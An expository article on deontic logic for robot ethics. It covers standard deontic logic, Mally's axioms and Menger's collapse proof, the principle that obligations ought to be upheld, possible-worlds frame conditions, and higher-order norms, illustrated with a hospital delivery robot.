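# Deontic logic for robot ethics: obligations, obligations to uphold obligations, and stringency

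## Obligation as a logical operator, and why it is applied to robots

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It is used to work out what follows from something being obligatory and which duties can hold together. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "that which is binding". Islamic scholars had noticed by the tenth century that "obligatory" behaves much like "necessary", but the first symbolic system did not appear until 1926. Computer scientists later took up the subject, and roboticists have been proposing uses for it since the early 2000s.

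Suppose a hospital robot must deliver a medicine to a ward by noon. It must also keep itself able to carry out its duties, which usually means charging its battery and staying out of corridors it cannot leave. Unlike the delivery, this second duty is about duties, and it can be written in logic in more than one way.

### Permission and prohibition

The operator O means "it is obligatory that". If m stands for "the medicine reaches the ward by noon", then Om means "it is obligatory that the medicine reaches the ward by noon". The formula doesn't specify an agent, and a nurse who brought the medicine by noon would make m true just as the robot would.

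With O and negation (¬, "not") in hand, the other notions need no new machinery:

- Permission: Pp means ¬O¬p. Something is permissible when its negation is not obligatory.
- Prohibition: Fp means O¬p. Something is prohibited when its negation is obligatory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), versions of this scheme go back to Ockham and Leibniz. In the scheme, p can also be optional, which means that neither p nor ¬p is obligatory. Optional is a wider notion than indifferent. The robot may stop to direct a lost visitor or may roll past, and few people would call that choice a matter of indifference, yet it gets the same formula as a choice between indifferent options.

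### Standard deontic logic

Logicians use standard deontic logic (SDL) as the benchmark for other deontic logics. SDL adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic. The arrow means "if … then".

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, its "then" part is obligatory too.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem. Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory.

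Most practical inferences rely on K. Let b be "the battery holds enough charge for the trip". Suppose it ought to be that the medicine arrives only if the battery holds enough charge, O(m → b). Together with Om, K yields Ob, so sufficient charge is also obligatory. An engineer has to supply the premise O(m → b), because no law of logic connects medicines to batteries.

Necessitation looks odd because it makes "the medicine arrives or it does not" obligatory. It also rules out a world with no obligations, such as the universe before there were rational agents. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits. Logicians keep it because it places SDL in a well-studied family, the modal logics of necessity and possibility.

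K and necessitation together imply that if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. Since "the medicine arrives" entails "the medicine arrives or the robot drops it down the stairwell", an obligation to deliver the medicine entails an obligation to deliver it or drop it. A robot that dropped the medicine would then have fulfilled one of its obligations. This is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941 using the example of an obligation to post a letter, which entails an obligation to post it or burn it. Some logicians reply that the inference is harmless and only misleading when said aloud, while others reject the principle behind it. The inference is not harmless for a machine that treats every derived obligation as a target in its own right, so a designer must at least account for the original duty alongside the obligations derived from it.

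### Ideal alternatives

Logicians usually interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything obligatory at that world is the case. Op is true at a world when p holds in all of its ideal alternatives. Pp is true when p holds in at least one of them, and Fp when p holds in none.

Suppose that in the actual world, w, the robot has let its battery run flat. The arrows lead to the ideal alternatives:

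```
w   battery flat, medicine late
|
|--> u   medicine on time, robot took the lift
|
|--> v   medicine on time, robot took the ramp
```

The medicine is on time in both u and v, so Om is true at w. The robot takes the lift in u but not in v, so taking the lift is optional. The medicine is late in neither, so its being late is prohibited, even though it is actually late.

Axiom D corresponds to the condition that every world has at least one arrow leading out of it. If Om and O¬m were both true at w, the medicine would have to be both on time and not on time at u, which is impossible. The condition also applies to u and v, so they need ideal alternatives of their own. SDL leaves open where the arrows from u and v lead, which doesn't affect Om at w but matters a great deal when one O is nested inside another.

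One can also define the arrows by ranking all the worlds from better to worse, as seen from w, and drawing arrows from w to the best ones. This gives the same logic, provided there are always best worlds. The possible-worlds treatment dates from around 1960 and is still in use. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses such a relation between worlds to represent an agent's obligations in the situation calculus, a formal language for reasoning about how actions change things.

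### Why obligation is not necessity

So far O looks like the box □ of ordinary modal logic, which means "it is necessary that". They differ because □p → p holds (if p is necessary, then p is true), but Op → p does not, since agents break their duties. At world w, for example, Om is true and m is false. Permission also differs from possibility, because whatever is true is possible but much of it is not permissible.

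□p → p holds when every world is one of its own alternatives. SDL drops that condition and requires only that every world have at least one alternative.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why the box would fail if an engineer used it to write a self-driving car's duties. A duty and its violation, □p and ¬p, would contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction, so the engineer could write nothing informative about what the car ought to do after breaking a rule. The hospital robot is in that situation at five past twelve, when the ward still needs the medicine and somebody ought to tell the nurse. Logicians call such a duty, which comes into force when another has been violated, a contrary-to-duty obligation.

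Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also distinguish four statements that engineers tend to conflate: the car *will* change lanes (perhaps because it hits a slippery patch), it *can* change lanes, it *sees to it* that it changes lanes, and it *ought* to change lanes. No two of these are equivalent. They also distinguish a system's mission from its obligations. The mission is to get from A to B, while the obligations constrain how the system gets there, and the system can violate them. This distinction is less clear in the hospital case, where the delivery is both the mission and an obligation.

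### Having a duty, reasoning about duties, and having a duty about duties

Three different things can go under the heading of a robot "with obligations".

Whether a robot has an obligation depends on its situation. Om can be true even if the robot's software contains only a map and a motor controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that takes a model of a car's controller and determines whether the system has a given obligation, so the car's own software does not need to contain the formula.

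A program that reasons about obligations must handle sentences containing O. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) built such a program for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The program uses written rules to work out what is obligatory at each step. For example, the centre cell is off-limits unless a sign has turned green. The version of the robot that puts law first then discards any push it predicts will break a rule.

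A program like this can reason correctly from a false premise and so derive an obligation that does not exist. One rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the forbidden cell if the cube has got in. This rule came into force 129 times for the law-abiding robot, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the forbidden cell, because the software had misjudged where the cube was.

This reflects an older philosophical distinction between granting a permission and reporting one. A warden who says "You may park here for one hour" can grant permission by saying so, whereas a passer-by who says the same words only reports a permission, and may be mistaken. The sentences a robot derives are like the passer-by's, in that they only report what the rules require.

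An obligation about an obligation is different again, because what is obligatory itself includes an obligation. Let Cp mean that the robot can make p true. The hospital robot's standing duty might be O(Op → Cp), which means that it ought to be the case that if something is obligatory, the robot can do it. This is a nested obligation because one O is inside the scope of the other. A more modest version is Op → OCp, which means that if something is obligatory, the robot ought to be able to do it. This version has no nested obligation and adds one ordinary duty for each duty the robot already has.

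The modest and nested versions are hard to tell apart in English. The modest version covers only the duties the robot actually has, but the inner O of the nested version applies at the ideal alternatives, where the robot may have more duties. If a nurse in one of those alternatives has also ordered a blood sample for one o'clock, the robot there must have enough charge for that errand too.

A robot can remain able to do its duty without doing it. For example, it can be fully charged and still sit in its dock until one o'clock. The upholding principle, O(Op → p), requires that obligations be fulfilled, and it is not a theorem of SDL.

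A robot can also behave as if it had such a duty without containing any formula for it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle with orders to fetch a victim named John, who has a deadline, while other victims wait elsewhere on the map. The "dutiful" agent makes a detour only if John's rescue stays feasible. In the paper's example, it passes up Sheila, collects John, and then picks up Max. An otherwise similar agent without that check goes for Sheila first, and John's deadline expires. The dutiful agent protects its ability to carry out its orders, which is very nearly the hospital robot's standing duty. It does this through its procedure for revising plans, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour alone whether its software contained a nested obligation.

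### The case for explicit duties, and the trouble with lists

Most AI systems get whatever good conduct they have from training. Drechsler and Plump (2026) argue in *Formal Raising* that training can make a bad action very unlikely but not impossible. With an explicit rule, they argue, one can sometimes prove that the action never happens within the modelled system. Their own program ranks ethical properties by priority, with protection of life at 100 and truthfulness at 50. When an attacker asks where somebody is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, but still records the lie as a violation. People can read the priorities and change them if they disagree.

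Drechsler and Plump stress that such a proof holds only relative to the chosen rules and the chosen model of the world, and they do not offer it as a proof of "the correct ethics". If the software classifies a piece of manipulation as harmless, the program will approve it and still be formally correct. The robot arm's forbidden-cell errors are the same kind of failure. An advantage of explicit rules, however, is that these errors could be counted. Waldner and colleagues log each verdict with the rule and the supposed facts behind it, so they can trace a failure to perception or to reasoning.

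Rules can be readable without being logical formulas. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put plain-English rules into the prompt of the model that steers a robot. They value these "constitutions" because people can interpret and modify them. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched human ones 84.3% of the time on their benchmark. This approach lets people inspect the rules but provides no proofs. A formal language may offer both, but it requires people to state the rules exactly.

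The standard objection is that any list of duties long enough to be useful will contradict itself somewhere or leave something out. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call for four minutes if a person is lying on the floor and does not agree to the call. Each rule is sensible, but if the alarm sounds one minute into that four-minute period, the robot cannot obey both. Such problems are not rare. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports 62 problems, including conflicts and redundancies, in 233 rules for nine systems, which teams including ethicists, lawyers and engineers had worked on.

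SDL handles this conflict badly. If c is "the robot calls", the two rules give Oc and O¬c, which contradict each other under axiom D. Dropping D removes that contradiction, but Oc and O¬c still imply Oq for any q, including "the robot floods the kitchen". This is because c → (¬c → q) is a logical truth, so it is obligatory by necessitation, and applying K twice gives Oq.

Still, the smoke rule and the consent rule conflicted before anyone formalised them, and Calinescu and colleagues describe software that finds such conflicts before the robot goes into service. Inconsistency is therefore a weaker argument against explicit rules than it first appears.

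Incompleteness is harder to deal with. SDL has a theorem that everything is obligatory, prohibited or optional, with no fourth category for matters the rules don't cover. But a list of duties may well not settle which of the three applies. A programmer who lets the robot do whatever the list does not forbid is assuming that anything not forbidden is permitted, which follows from neither the list nor the logic. One remedy is to add an operator meaning "according to the hospital's rules", so that a formula can state that the rules leave a matter undecided.

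Software can also test a list for omissions, but only against dangers that someone has thought to write down. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) drew up nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre, revised them with outside experts, and made it possible to add or remove rules later. The nine rules still don't cover a patient's severe physical problems, which are left to the robot's ordinary mission software.

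## The first axioms, 1926 to 1965: what is obligatory ought to be the case

The upholding principle, O(Op → p), follows from the axioms of the first published deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally set out in 1926, but it is not a theorem of standard deontic logic. Mally's system failed for reasons that have little to do with the principle, and the logicians who rebuilt the subject in the 1950s had to decide again whether to accept it.

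### Mally's five axioms

Mally wrote that everybody was talking about "self-determination" in 1919, and that trying to get clear about the word led him to the concept of ought. He wanted axioms for this concept that could serve as the foundation of an exact ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, he meant them to govern correct willing as well as obligation. His formulas are about states of affairs, such as the medicine being on the ward, rather than actions, such as delivering it.

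Mally started from ordinary propositional logic. He added a sign for "ought" (written O here) and a constant U for "the unconditionally obligatory". He also defined "A requires B" as A → OB, which means that if A is the case, then B is obligatory. His axioms were:

- I. If A requires B, and B → C, then A requires C.
- II. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together.
- III. A requires B if and only if O(A → B).
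- IV. U is obligatory.
- V. U does not require ¬U.

Written out in full, Axiom III is (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B). Now put OA in place of A, and A in place of B:

(OA → OA) ↔ O(OA → A)

The left side is trivially true, so the right side, which is the upholding principle, is true as well. Lokhorst and Goble (2004) give this derivation in *Mally's Deontic Logic* to make a different point. Mally's own version of Axiom IV read "there is a U such that U is obligatory", and they observe that Axiom III already makes something obligatory, namely OA → A. The upholding principle is not among Mally's thirty-six numbered theorems, but OOA ↔ OA is, so he was at least willing to put one ought inside another.

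### Menger's proof that obligation collapses into truth

In 1939 Karl Menger showed that Mally's axioms imply A ↔ OA, which means that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case. The proof below follows the Stanford entry and differs slightly from Menger's own.

The first half shows that A implies OA.

1. Suppose A is true. Then B → A is true for any B at all, because a conditional with a true "then" part is true.
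2. OB → OB is also true, so by Mally's definition OB requires B.
3. Axiom I combines these two: OB requires A, which means OB → OA.
4. Now pick a B that is obligatory, and OA follows. U will do, by Axiom IV. So will OA → A, the upholding principle's own content.

The second half shows that OA implies A.

1. Suppose OA is true and A is false.
2. U → OA is true because OA is true, so U requires A.
3. A → ¬U is true because A is false.
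4. By Axiom I, U requires ¬U, which Axiom V denies. So OA cannot be true while A is false.

If the hospital robot's medicine arrives late, then in Mally's system it ought to arrive late. Menger pointed out that the sign for "ought" therefore has no effect, since it can be "cancelled or inserted in any formula at any place we please". Mally had found several of his theorems surprising, and had paraphrased one as "the facts ought to be the case". He kept the axioms and concluded that he had discovered a special notion of willing in accordance with the facts, but almost no later logician has agreed.

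The upholding principle can serve as a premise in the first half of the proof, but so can any other obligation. The problem comes from Axiom I, which lets an accidental fact transmit obligation. In the Stanford entry's example, a thief ought to go to jail and happens to be so ill that jail will kill him. Axiom I then makes it obligatory that he die.

Axiom III is no better. Suppose the smoke alarm stays silent all morning. Then "if the alarm sounds, the robot ought to flood the kitchen" is true because its "if" part is false. It follows by Axiom III that the robot is obligated to flood the kitchen if the alarm sounds, although nobody issued such a rule.

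Other early logicians made mistakes like Mally's. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, report that Hofstadter and McKinsey published a logic of imperatives in 1939 in which "do p" turned out to be equivalent to p. In the same year, Kurt Grelling proposed a rule that implies that if something happens that ought not to happen, it ought to happen.

The mistake is still easy to make. Suppose an engineer writes every conditional duty as O(p → q) and lets the program infer Oq from that formula and p. O(p → p) is a theorem of SDL, so the program can infer Op from p, and everything that happens is obligatory. If p is false, then ¬p is obligatory, and by axiom D, p is not obligatory. So p is obligatory exactly when it is true, which is Mally's equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* credit this observation to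 Smith (1994). To infer Oq safely from O(p → q), the program needs Op as its other premise, not p.

### Whether the principle survives the repairs

Mally derived the upholding principle from a bad axiom. Whether the principle still follows once the axiom is fixed depends on the fix, and Lokhorst and Goble work through two.

One can keep all five axioms and change the underlying logic. In relevance logic, the two parts of a conditional must be connected in some way, so A no longer implies B → A, and step 1 of Menger's proof fails. Lokhorst and Goble used a computer program to confirm that neither half of the collapse is derivable. In this system, three simpler formulas can replace Axioms I to III, one of which is O(OA → A).

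The other option keeps classical logic. It treats "requires" as a basic notion instead of defining it, and applies Axiom I only where B → C is provable, not merely true. The result is SDL plus the assertion that U is obligatory. This system lacks OOA → OA. That formula follows from the upholding principle by axiom K (shown below), so the system must lack the upholding principle too.

So the principle doesn't depend on Mally's errors, but a classical logician who wants it has to add it deliberately.

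### Who stated it first

In 1951 the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright restarted the subject with a system that could not express the principle. His O attached only to names of kinds of act, such as "running". "Running is obligatory" is a sentence, not the name of an act, so O could not attach to it a second time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, von Wright's language also ruled out mixed formulas such as Op → p, and even the statement that a duty exists and has been broken (Op and ¬p).

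Arthur Prior seems to have begun the return to propositions in 1955. Alan Ross Anderson followed in 1956, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka in 1957, and von Wright himself soon after. Once O applied to sentences, O(Op → p) was well-formed, so someone could propose it as a law.

Hilpinen and McNamara cite Kanger's 1957 work and a 1971 paper by Hintikka for the principle. On that evidence, Kanger has the best claim to have stated it first, though Mally's axioms had implied it three decades earlier. Kanger may have stated it before 1957, because his work had circulated as a manuscript since 1950. Hilpinen and McNamara describe Prior as contributing to the language that made the principle expressible. They say the principle "seems a valid principle" when O means "it ought to be that". That reading matters because "it ought to be that people keep their promises" sounds much less like an order to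 anyone in particular than "it is obligatory that people keep their promises".

Kanger and Hintikka were also among the first to interpret obligation using alternative possible worlds. This let logicians examine a principle like this one in a new way, by asking how the arrows between worlds have to run for it to hold.

### What each formula demands of the arrows

The arrows again lead from a world to its ideal alternatives, and SDL requires only that every world have at least one. Three formulas with nested obligations need more than that:

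| Formula | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|
| O(Op → p) | If an arrow runs from w to v, another runs from v to itself. |
| Op → OOp | If arrows run from w to v and from v to u, an arrow runs from w to u (transitivity). |
| OOp → Op | If an arrow runs from w to v, there is a world u with arrows from w to u and from u to v (density). |

The first condition means that every ideal alternative is ideal by its own standard. This is enough to make O(Op → p) true at w. If Op is true at an ideal alternative v of w, then p is true at every ideal alternative of v, including v itself. So Op → p is true at every ideal alternative of w, as O(Op → p) requires.

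The condition is also necessary. If some ideal alternative v of w has no arrow to itself, let p be true everywhere except at v. Then Op is true at v but p is false there, so the upholding principle fails at w.

Transitivity implies that a duty in the actual world is also a duty in every ideal alternative. If the medicine is actually due by noon, it is due by noon in all of them. This isn't obviously right, because in one ideal alternative a nurse might bring the medicine at eleven as a matter of routine, and the ward might never have set a deadline. The upholding principle doesn't have this implication, so one can accept it while rejecting Op → OOp.

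Density implies that if p is obligatory in all of a world's ideal alternatives, then p is obligatory in that world. Suppose OOp is true at w, and let v be any ideal alternative of w. By density, w has an ideal alternative u such that v is an ideal alternative of u. Op is true at u, so p is true at v. This holds for every such v, so Op is true at w.

An arrow from v to itself always satisfies density, because v can play the part of the world in between. So the upholding principle should imply OOp → Op, and axiom K proves it in one step. With Op as the "if" part and p as the "then" part, K reads:

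O(Op → p) → (OOp → Op)

If the upholding principle is an axiom, OOp → Op follows at once.

The converse does not hold, as the Stanford supplement shows with a model. Another example has three worlds, each with arrows to the other two but not to itself. Any two worlds have the third between them, so density holds and so does OOp → Op. But no world is ideal by its own standard. If p is false at just one world, Op is still true there, so a duty is broken at that world, which is an ideal alternative for each of the other two.

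### A model with three worlds

The following model satisfies every axiom of SDL but violates the upholding principle. Its only arrows go from w0 to w1, from w1 to w2, and from w2 to itself. Let p be true only at w2.

```
w0 ----> w1 ----> w2 ---+
                   ^    |
                   +----+
p false  p false  p true
```

Working from right to left gives this table:

| World | p | Op | OOp | O(Op → p) |
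|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | false | false | true | false |
| w1 | false | true | true | true |
| w2 | true | true | true | true |

The only ideal alternative to w1 is w2, where p is true, so Op is true at w1. The only ideal alternative to w0 is w1, where Op is true but p is false, so OOp is true at w0 and Op is false there. So at w0 it is obligatory that p be obligatory, but p is not obligatory.

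Both Op and ¬p are true at w1, so O(Op & ¬p) is true at w0. In words, it ought to be that a certain duty exists and that somebody breaks it. SDL allows this because it requires the ideal alternatives of w0 to meet the standards of w0 but does not require them to meet their own.

Adding an arrow from w1 to itself removes the anomaly. The worlds reachable from w1 are then w1 and w2, and p is false at one of them, so Op is no longer true at w1 and OOp is no longer true at w0. Every world with an incoming arrow now has an arrow to itself, so the upholding principle holds at every world.

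The repair made p no longer obligatory at w1, where p is still false. Another repair would keep the duty and change what counts as ideal at w0, by redirecting its arrow from w1 to w2. Then p would be obligatory at w0 as well. Both repairs satisfy the upholding principle, because it excludes only ideal alternatives in which a duty is broken. It allows alternatives where the duty is fulfilled and alternatives where there is no duty, without ranking them.

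The original model looks much more reasonable with a small change: w0 has arrows to both w1 and w2, while w1 still has no arrow to itself. Let p be "the medicine reaches the ward by noon", and suppose that the hospital's rules at w0 do not themselves require delivery by noon but do require the ward to adopt a noon deadline. The ward has adopted the deadline at both w1 and w2, so both worlds satisfy the rules at w0, even though the medicine comes late at w1 and on time at w2.

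OOp is still true at w0 and Op is still false, but this no longer sounds like a paradox, because there ought to be a deadline and there isn't one yet. Anyone who accepts OOp → Op has to either explain why this description is wrong or say that the two O's in OOp have different meanings. Ruth Barcan Marcus criticised the nesting of obligations as early as 1966.

### The Anderson-Kanger reduction

Kanger and Anderson independently defined O using necessity instead of taking it as a basic sign. Their definition provides the best formal argument for the upholding principle.

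In Kanger's version, d is a constant meaning "all normative demands are met". Obligation is then defined as follows:

Op means □(d → p).

Something is obligatory when it is necessary for all demands to be met. The medicine's arrival is obligatory if the demands cannot all be met without it. Kanger needs one special axiom, ◇d, which means that it is possible for all demands to be met. Like axiom D, it rules out conflicting obligations. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, d would necessitate a contradiction, so d would be impossible.

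Anderson instead defined obligation by what follows from violating it. His constant s stood for something like a sanction or a liability to one, and Op meant □(¬p → s), which says that necessarily, if p is false, the sanction is in force. If s is the negation of d, the two definitions are equivalent.

The idea has a long history. Leibniz defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic*, Menger's 1939 paper, which also refuted Mally's system, analysed "I command p" as "unless p, something unpleasant will happen".

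With only the minimal logic of necessity, known as K, this reduction yields exactly the theorems of SDL. But Leibniz, Kanger and Anderson all had in mind a kind of necessity that implies truth, for which □p → p holds. Logicians call this axiom T. Adding it gives a short proof of the upholding principle:

1. □(d → p) → (d → p). This is an instance of T.
2. d → (□(d → p) → p). This is line 1 with its conditions in a different order.
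3. □(d → (□(d → p) → p)). Line 2 is a theorem, so it is necessary.
4. O(Op → p). The inner □(d → p) is Op, and the outer □(d → …) is another O.

Line 2 is the claim that if all demands are met, then p is true if it is obligatory. This is surely part of what "all demands are met" means, but it does not follow from the reduction without T.

If we read the arrows of the three-world model as leading to possible worlds, and let d be true at all three, then p is obligatory but false at w1. Yet d is true there, so w1 is labelled as a world in which all demands are met when one isn't. Axiom T prevents this mislabelling. A logician who takes the reduction seriously therefore has a reason to accept the upholding principle, and both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Hilpinen and McNamara conclude that SDL is too weak from this point of view.

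There are reasons to doubt that the reduction is a good account of obligation. They don't affect the proof, but they do affect whether it shows anything about obligation. If d means that all obligations have been fulfilled, the definition of obligation is circular. If d means that circumstances are ideal, it may include generous acts beyond anyone's duty, which the definition would make obligatory. Anderson's sanction avoids the circularity only if one can explain liability to punishment without mentioning what is permissible.

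The reduction also implies Op → ◇p, a weak form of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If p is necessary for meeting all demands, and it is possible to meet them all, then p is possible. The Stanford supplement raises the case of a debtor who has gambled away his last dime. He can't pay tonight, but he still owes the money. Under this formula, a hospital robot that let its battery run flat would no longer be obligated to deliver the medicine.

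Richmond Thomason suggested in 1981 that we judge such cases in two ways. When deciding what to do now, we consider only what is still possible, but when passing judgement, we consider the options that were open earlier. The robot could have charged its battery at nine, so its obligation stands by the second standard.

### One lapse and two broken obligations

Let m again mean that the medicine reaches the ward by noon. Suppose Om is true but the medicine is late, so m is false. Then Om → m is also false, because its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. But the upholding principle makes Om → m obligatory. So by being late once, the robot leaves unfulfilled both the obligation to deliver the medicine by noon and the obligation that the medicine arrive by noon if its doing so is obligatory.

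The count of violated obligations stops at two, even though the upholding principle can be applied again. Let q be Om → m. Oq is true and q is false, so Oq → q is false, and the upholding principle makes Oq → q obligatory as well. But Oq is a theorem once the upholding principle is an axiom, so Oq → q is true in exactly the same cases as q, and this third obligation is only a longer form of the second.

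The double violation also occurs in plain SDL, so it is not an objection to the upholding principle in particular. The formula m → (Om → m) is a truth of propositional logic, because anything implies a true statement. Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory, so Om implies O(Om → m) without any new axiom. Every duty the robot actually has therefore comes with an obligation to uphold it.

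The axiom therefore makes a difference only for things that are not obligatory in the actual world but might be in an ideal alternative. This matches the table for the three-world model, where the upholding principle fails only at w0, the only world where p is not obligatory.

The second obligation is also very weak, because Om → m is equivalent to "either the medicine is not obligatory or it arrives". Ross's paradox has the same pattern. A program that summed penalties over every obligation it could derive would count one late delivery twice. Worse, a program that treated Om → m as a separate goal could achieve it by getting the order cancelled.

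SDL on its own makes only logical truths obligatory. Adding the upholding principle as an axiom also makes Op → p obligatory when p is not yet obligatory, although Op → p is not a logical truth and whether it holds depends on what happens. Even if a robot's list of duties is empty, it then follows from logic alone that it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled.

### How bad is a world with a broken duty?

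Brian Chellas compared the upholding principle with OOp → Op in his 1980 textbook on modal logic. He remarked that if the principle holds and there are any unfulfilled obligations, then ours is "one of the worst of all possible worlds". This conclusion would follow even from a minor failure, such as a late delivery.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* called the remark misleading. The semantics of SDL only sorts worlds by whether they are ideal alternatives of a given world. It doesn't rank worlds as better or worse, so no world can be among the worst. The current edition drops the correction and refers the reader to Chellas's discussion.

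The upholding principle does imply that a world with a broken duty is not an ideal alternative of any world. Suppose Op is true and p is false at some world j. If an arrow ran to j from any world, the frame condition would require an arrow from j to itself. Since Op is true at j, p would then have to be true at j, but p is false there. So no arrow leads to j.

A world can be nearly ideal and still not be among any world's ideal alternatives. If we also ranked the worlds, one in which the medicine arrives at one minute past noon could rank just below the ideal alternatives. The principle puts it in the same class as a world in which the hospital burns down, but only because there are just two classes.

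The exclusion can still be too strict, because different worlds can have different rules. Suppose a hospital has no delivery deadlines, and consider a world in which it has introduced a noon deadline and the robot arrives at five past. The hospital's original rules allow delivery at any time of day, so by those rules nothing has gone wrong in that world. The upholding principle still forbids counting that world as ideal. If O means "it ought to be that", this verdict seems right, since a deadline, once introduced, ought to be met. If O means "according to this hospital's rules", the verdict is right only if the original rules require compliance with deadlines not yet introduced. That depends on what the rules contain, so an axiom can't settle it.

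## Obligations about obligations, from 1966: whose duty, and in what sense

The formula OOp uses the same sign for both obligations, but in ordinary English the two often differ in meaning. The outer and inner duties also often belong to different people, and the formula doesn't specify who has either duty.

### Parking on highways

Ruth Barcan Marcus raised the first problem. She had published the first formal systems of quantified modal logic in 1946, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024). Her three-page paper in the journal *Mind*, *Iterated Deontic Modalities* (1966), discusses sentences such as "Parking on highways ought to be forbidden".

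Let p be "nobody parks on a highway". The obvious translation of Marcus's sentence is OOp. People usually say such a thing because parking is not yet forbidden, so they also believe ¬Op. The situation is like that of the ward that ought to have a noon deadline but has none. Under the upholding principle, the two beliefs can't both be true, because if there ought to be a parking ban, there already is one.

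The principle can survive if "ought" and "forbidden" express different senses of O. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (2)*, a popular account of Marcus's views, describes two readings. On the evaluative reading, Op means that p is right, or is how things ought to be, whether or not anyone has ordered it. On the prescriptive reading, Op is like a command. In the highway sentence, "ought" evaluates and "forbidden" refers to a prescription.

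With two readings for each O, every nested formula has four:

| Outer O | Inner O | OOp | O(Op → p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluates | evaluates | It ought to be that p ought to be. | It ought to be that p is the case if it ought to be. |
| evaluates | prescribes | There ought to be a rule requiring p. | It ought to be that people obey any rule requiring p. |
| prescribes | prescribes | Somebody must make a rule requiring p. | People must obey any rule requiring p. |
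| prescribes | evaluates | Somebody must make it so that p ought to be. | Somebody must bring about p if it ought to be. |

In the first row OOp sounds like a stammer and the upholding principle is close to trivial. The second row is Marcus's case.

The third row is easy to misread. 3:16 AM glosses OOp as "Do what I just told you to do" and gives the example of a parent telling a child to follow the posted rules at a swimming pool. But the child can obey that parent at a pool with no posted rules, so the instruction is an instance of O(Op → p) and doesn't require anyone to post rules.

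In the last row, a judgment about how the world ought to be becomes a duty to act. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, starts from a "general obligation to bring about whatever ought to be the case". That is a strong assumption. Nobody ought to die of hunger, so on this principle somebody, possibly the hospital robot, has a duty to feed everyone.

Separating the readings also blocks the argument against the campaigner. Write O₁ for evaluation and O₂ for prescription. The upholding principle in the second row is O₁(O₂p → p), and axiom K now gives only this:

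O₁O₂p → O₁p

If there ought to be a ban on parking, then it ought to be that nobody parks, but it no longer follows that anybody has banned parking.

Even the weaker conclusion is risky as advice. Suppose a hospital ought to have a rule that robots keep left in the corridors, but it has no rule and everybody keeps right. In the ideal alternatives the rule exists and robots keep left, so it ought to be, in the evaluative sense, that robots keep left. A robot that acted on this today would run into people, because O₁p describes the ideal alternatives and the robot has to act in a hospital without the rule.

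### Von Wright on making rules

In a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), available online as the Gifford Archives' *Norms of Higher Order*, von Wright treated nested norms as norms about issuing or cancelling prescriptions. He doubted whether there can be a norm about the mere existence of another norm. But a prescription exists because somebody issued it, and issuing is an action that another norm can require, permit or forbid. The same is true of cancelling a prescription.

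First-order norms are about ordinary actions, second-order norms are about issuing or cancelling first-order norms, and so on. If the hospital's board permits a ward manager to set delivery deadlines, and the manager orders the robot to deliver by noon, the board's permission is a second-order norm and the manager's order is a first-order norm.

Von Wright thought permissions were the most interesting higher-order norms because they delegate power. On his account, delegated power includes the freedom not to use it. But city magistrates might have both a right to regulate parking and an order to regulate it in some way. They can then choose the regulations, but not whether to have any.

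This gives "valid" a precise meaning. A norm is valid if another norm permits its author to issue it, and invalid if another norm forbids that. If the board has forbidden the night porter to give the robot orders, and the porter orders it into the pharmacy, the order exists but is invalid. An order can be both valid and invalid if one superior permits the porter to give it and another forbids it.

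A hospital rule that people may issue only the orders they have permission to issue has to exempt the highest authority. Von Wright noticed that if such a rule covered everyone and no permissions existed yet, it would forbid the act of issuing it.

Von Wright also found it "very puzzling" whether the board can permit the manager to order the robot into a room and also permit the pharmacist to forbid it to enter. If a permission is only a promise to leave its holder alone, the board can consistently give both. But if a permission is a right, the board must also stop others from interfering with it, and the pharmacist's ban would interfere with the manager's order. Von Wright preferred to treat delegated powers as rights. In such a system, subordinates can only "transmit" the will of the highest authority and never contradict it.

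Twenty years later, von Wright (1983), in *Norms of higher order*, turned the idea of transmission into a result about formal systems. He took norms to be neither true nor false, so he needed a new account of what it is for one norm to entail another:

- Two norms contradict each other when their contents do.
- The negation-norm of an obligation is a permission to the contrary, and the negation-norm of a permission is an obligation to the contrary.
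- One norm entails another when it contradicts the other's negation-norm.

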